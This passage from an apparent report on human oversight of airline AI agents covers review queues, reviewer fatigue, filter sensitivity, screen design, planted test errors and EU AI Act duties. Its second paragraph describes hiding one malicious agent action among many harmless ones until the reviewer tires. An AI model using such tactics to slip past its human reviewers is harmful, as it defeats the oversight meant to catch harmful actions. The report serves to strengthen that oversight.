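These numbers come from a formula Turan chose, not from measurements of human fatigue. The result follows from the formula's assumption that reliability drops steeply after a certain number of reviews. The model also leaves out breaks and assumes a rested reviewer makes no mistakes. Its "dangerous" actions include the 52 that only needed approval, such as deploying software to a test server. A real reviewer might be right to approve many of these, but the simulation can count those approvals as misses.

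Turan also had a language model label the actions in three roles. It marked 45 actions as safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic one. Agreement among the three roles was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this.

In the same model, an attacker could hide one malicious action among many harmless ones and wait for the reviewer to tire. With a capacity of 25 and a guard that sent 88% of harmless actions to review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guard sent only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. This assumes that the more selective guard still sends the malicious action to the reviewer.

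### A worked example with 2,000 actions a day

Suppose the airline's agents propose 2,000 actions a day, of which 20 are harmful, and one supervisor reviews whatever a filter selects. A sensitive filter sends her 117 actions, including 18 of the harmful ones. A stricter filter, which selects only actions with stronger signs of trouble, sends her 46, including 16 of the harmful ones. The catch rates in the table are assumptions.

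| | Sensitive filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Actions sent to review | 117 | 46 |
| Harmful actions among them | 18 | 16 |
| Assumed catch rate | 60% | 95% |
| Harmful actions the reviewer stops | 10.8 | 15.2 |
| Harmful actions the reviewer misses | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Harmful actions the filter misses | 2 | 4 |

The stricter filter stops about four more harmful actions a day, even though it fails to flag twice as many as the sensitive filter does. The sensitive filter adds 71 reviews to find two more harmful actions, and in this example the extra work makes the supervisor miss far more than two that they would otherwise have caught.

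The conclusion reverses if her attention holds up better. Let h be her catch rate with 117 reviews and s her catch rate with 46. The sensitive filter stops more harmful actions when:

18h > 16s, or h > 0.89s

The stricter filter stops more harm only if the sensitive filter's longer queue lowers her catch rate by more than a ninth of what it is with the shorter queue. For example, if she catches 95% with the shorter queue, the sensitive filter is better as long as she catches more than about 84% with the longer one. If she catches 60% with the longer queue, the stricter filter is better only if she catches more than 67.5% with the shorter one.

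The airline could also hire more reviewers. If three people shared the 117 actions, each would review 39. At a catch rate of 95%, they would stop about 17 harmful actions, two more than one person with the stricter filter. Whether this is worth the extra wages depends on what a harmful action costs.

Both assumed rates may be too high. If the supervisor performs like Anthropic's testers, she catches 17% of the harmful actions in her first 50 reviews and 5% after that. If the harmful actions are spread evenly through the queue, she still stops more with the stricter filter (2.7 a day, compared with 1.8 with the sensitive one), but at least 17 of the 20 harmful actions go ahead either way. A supervisor whose main job is reviewing should do better than testers who answered prompts while doing other work, but the airline has to measure this before it relies on her.

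A longer queue also leads to more false refusals. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), reviewers using the best of four screens rejected about 14% of harmless requests. At that rate, the supervisor would wrongly refuse 14 passengers a day with the sensitive filter and four with the stricter one.

### Choosing what goes into the queue

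The test for assigning a rule to code, a model or a person also suggests which actions should wait for human review. A person should review an action before it runs when it is hard to undo and there is real doubt about the facts or the rule. If an action is easy to undo, the airline can let it run and check a sample of such actions later.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed another 115, and found that practitioners already consider an action's risk and scope when they grant permission. The researchers recommend that software make clear whether the user can reverse an action. None of the studies here compared a queue built on reversibility and doubt with other ways of selecting requests, so this advice rests more on reasoning than on tests.

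A company shouldn't expect users to choose which actions need their review. Yan had a third group of participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the questionable actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked fewer questionable actions than the participants who reviewed every action individually.

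Hossain and colleagues suggest a way to identify doubtful cases. Their monitor labels each action as allowed, a violation or, when the records are incomplete, unknown. In their tests, the software blocked unknown cases as well as violations. With one of the two agents they tested, this cut the harmful actions carried out from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, while completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 to 100. When the researchers removed some of the records, completion of harmless tasks dropped to 76.7%. They propose sending unknown cases to a person instead, with a note on what is missing, but they haven't tested this.

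### Showing the clause and the evidence

The same study provides the best evidence on what a reviewer should see. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks for permission to send it. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look normal, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

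Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions with one of four screens. Half of the requests were harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
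| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising them around the consequence may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the effect could be anything from 20 fewer harmful approvals per 100 to four more. For harm that depended on a chain of several steps, the last two screens did equally badly, each with seven harmful approvals out of 30. Results may differ in ordinary work, where harmful requests are much rarer.

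For the upgrade case, the supervisor's screen could quote the clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" and show the exact flight change. It could also state that the airline sold the ticket as basic economy and that another agent upgraded it an hour ago. The software should take these facts from the booking records, as a guard does. Her approval should cover only the call on the screen, so any change to the flight or price requires a new approval.

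Reading this takes longer than clicking "approve". At 33 seconds each, 117 requests take a little over an hour. But a disputed policy question may take five minutes, and at that rate 117 requests would take almost ten hours and 46 would take just under four. The airline should base the length of the queue on how long the hardest cases take to review.

### Testing attention with planted errors

An airline can measure a reviewer's catch rate by planting known errors in her queue. Mitchell and colleagues call these "canaries" and suggest that a missed one should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining, but they did not test this proposal. Anthropic's experiment shows that the method can reveal inattention. The researchers made the test safe by changing only the text on the screen, so approving the dangerous command did nothing.

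Planted errors should resemble the mistakes the agents make, such as a wrong cabin class or a missing confirmation. They should appear at different times of day, because an average can hide a decline in the last hour. Planting two errors a day gives 40 in a month of 20 working days. If the supervisor catches 24 of the 40, her true catch rate is probably between 45% and 74%. If she catches 38, it is probably between 84% and 99%. A month is therefore enough to tell a 60% reviewer from a 95% one, but not to detect small changes.

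Immediate feedback may improve attention for a short time. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 50% of hidden faults when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The first result comes from 12 people and the second from six, and across the whole experiment participants did no better after an obvious failure than before one. Still, an airline shouldn't plant two errors close together, because the reviewer may be more alert than usual when she reaches the second.

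After the same participants saw their results halfway through the experiment, the share of faults they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Practice may explain some of this increase, since the experiment had no control group. Showing reviewers what they missed takes little effort, so it is worth trying.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance and that managers may misuse the data. Reviewers should know that the airline plants errors. The results are more useful for adjusting queue length than for ranking reviewers, because ranked reviewers might start refusing anything unusual to protect their scores.

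### Rotating reviewers and keeping their skills

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that no one person handles too many of the agents' submissions, and taking a second look at long runs of approvals by the same reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues add enforced breaks and regular practice without AI. Neither study tested these measures. The best support for shorter sessions is the drop in Anthropic's data after 50 prompts, which may partly reflect differences between testers.

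Supervisors at the airline could spend part of each shift handling bookings themselves, which would break up the reviewing and keep them familiar with the fare rules. The airline should also avoid judging them by how many requests they clear per hour, because the easiest way to meet such a target is to approve everything.

### Turning rulings into policy text

Adding each ruling on an unclear clause to the written policy also shortens the review queue. If 12 of the 46 daily requests concern upgraded basic economy tickets, one added sentence can remove all 12 from the queue.

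Clicking "approve" is not enough evidence that a user wants a standing rule. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, and that users need a way to reject one action without ruling out the whole approach. Permanent rules made in haste can also be far too broad. Anthropic reports that 43% of active users of its command-line tool had rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything.

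The supervisor should therefore record a short reason and choose whether her decision applies to this passenger only or to all similar cases. She should limit an exception for a family emergency to that passenger, but make her decision on the upgrade question a rule.

### The duty of oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

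Changing flights and issuing certificates are not on that list, so Article 14 probably won't cover the airline's service desk. It would cover an agent that the airline used to screen job applicants. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically meet these demands at every decision. A record of how many planted errors its own overseers catch would give the airline some evidence of whether they can meet them.
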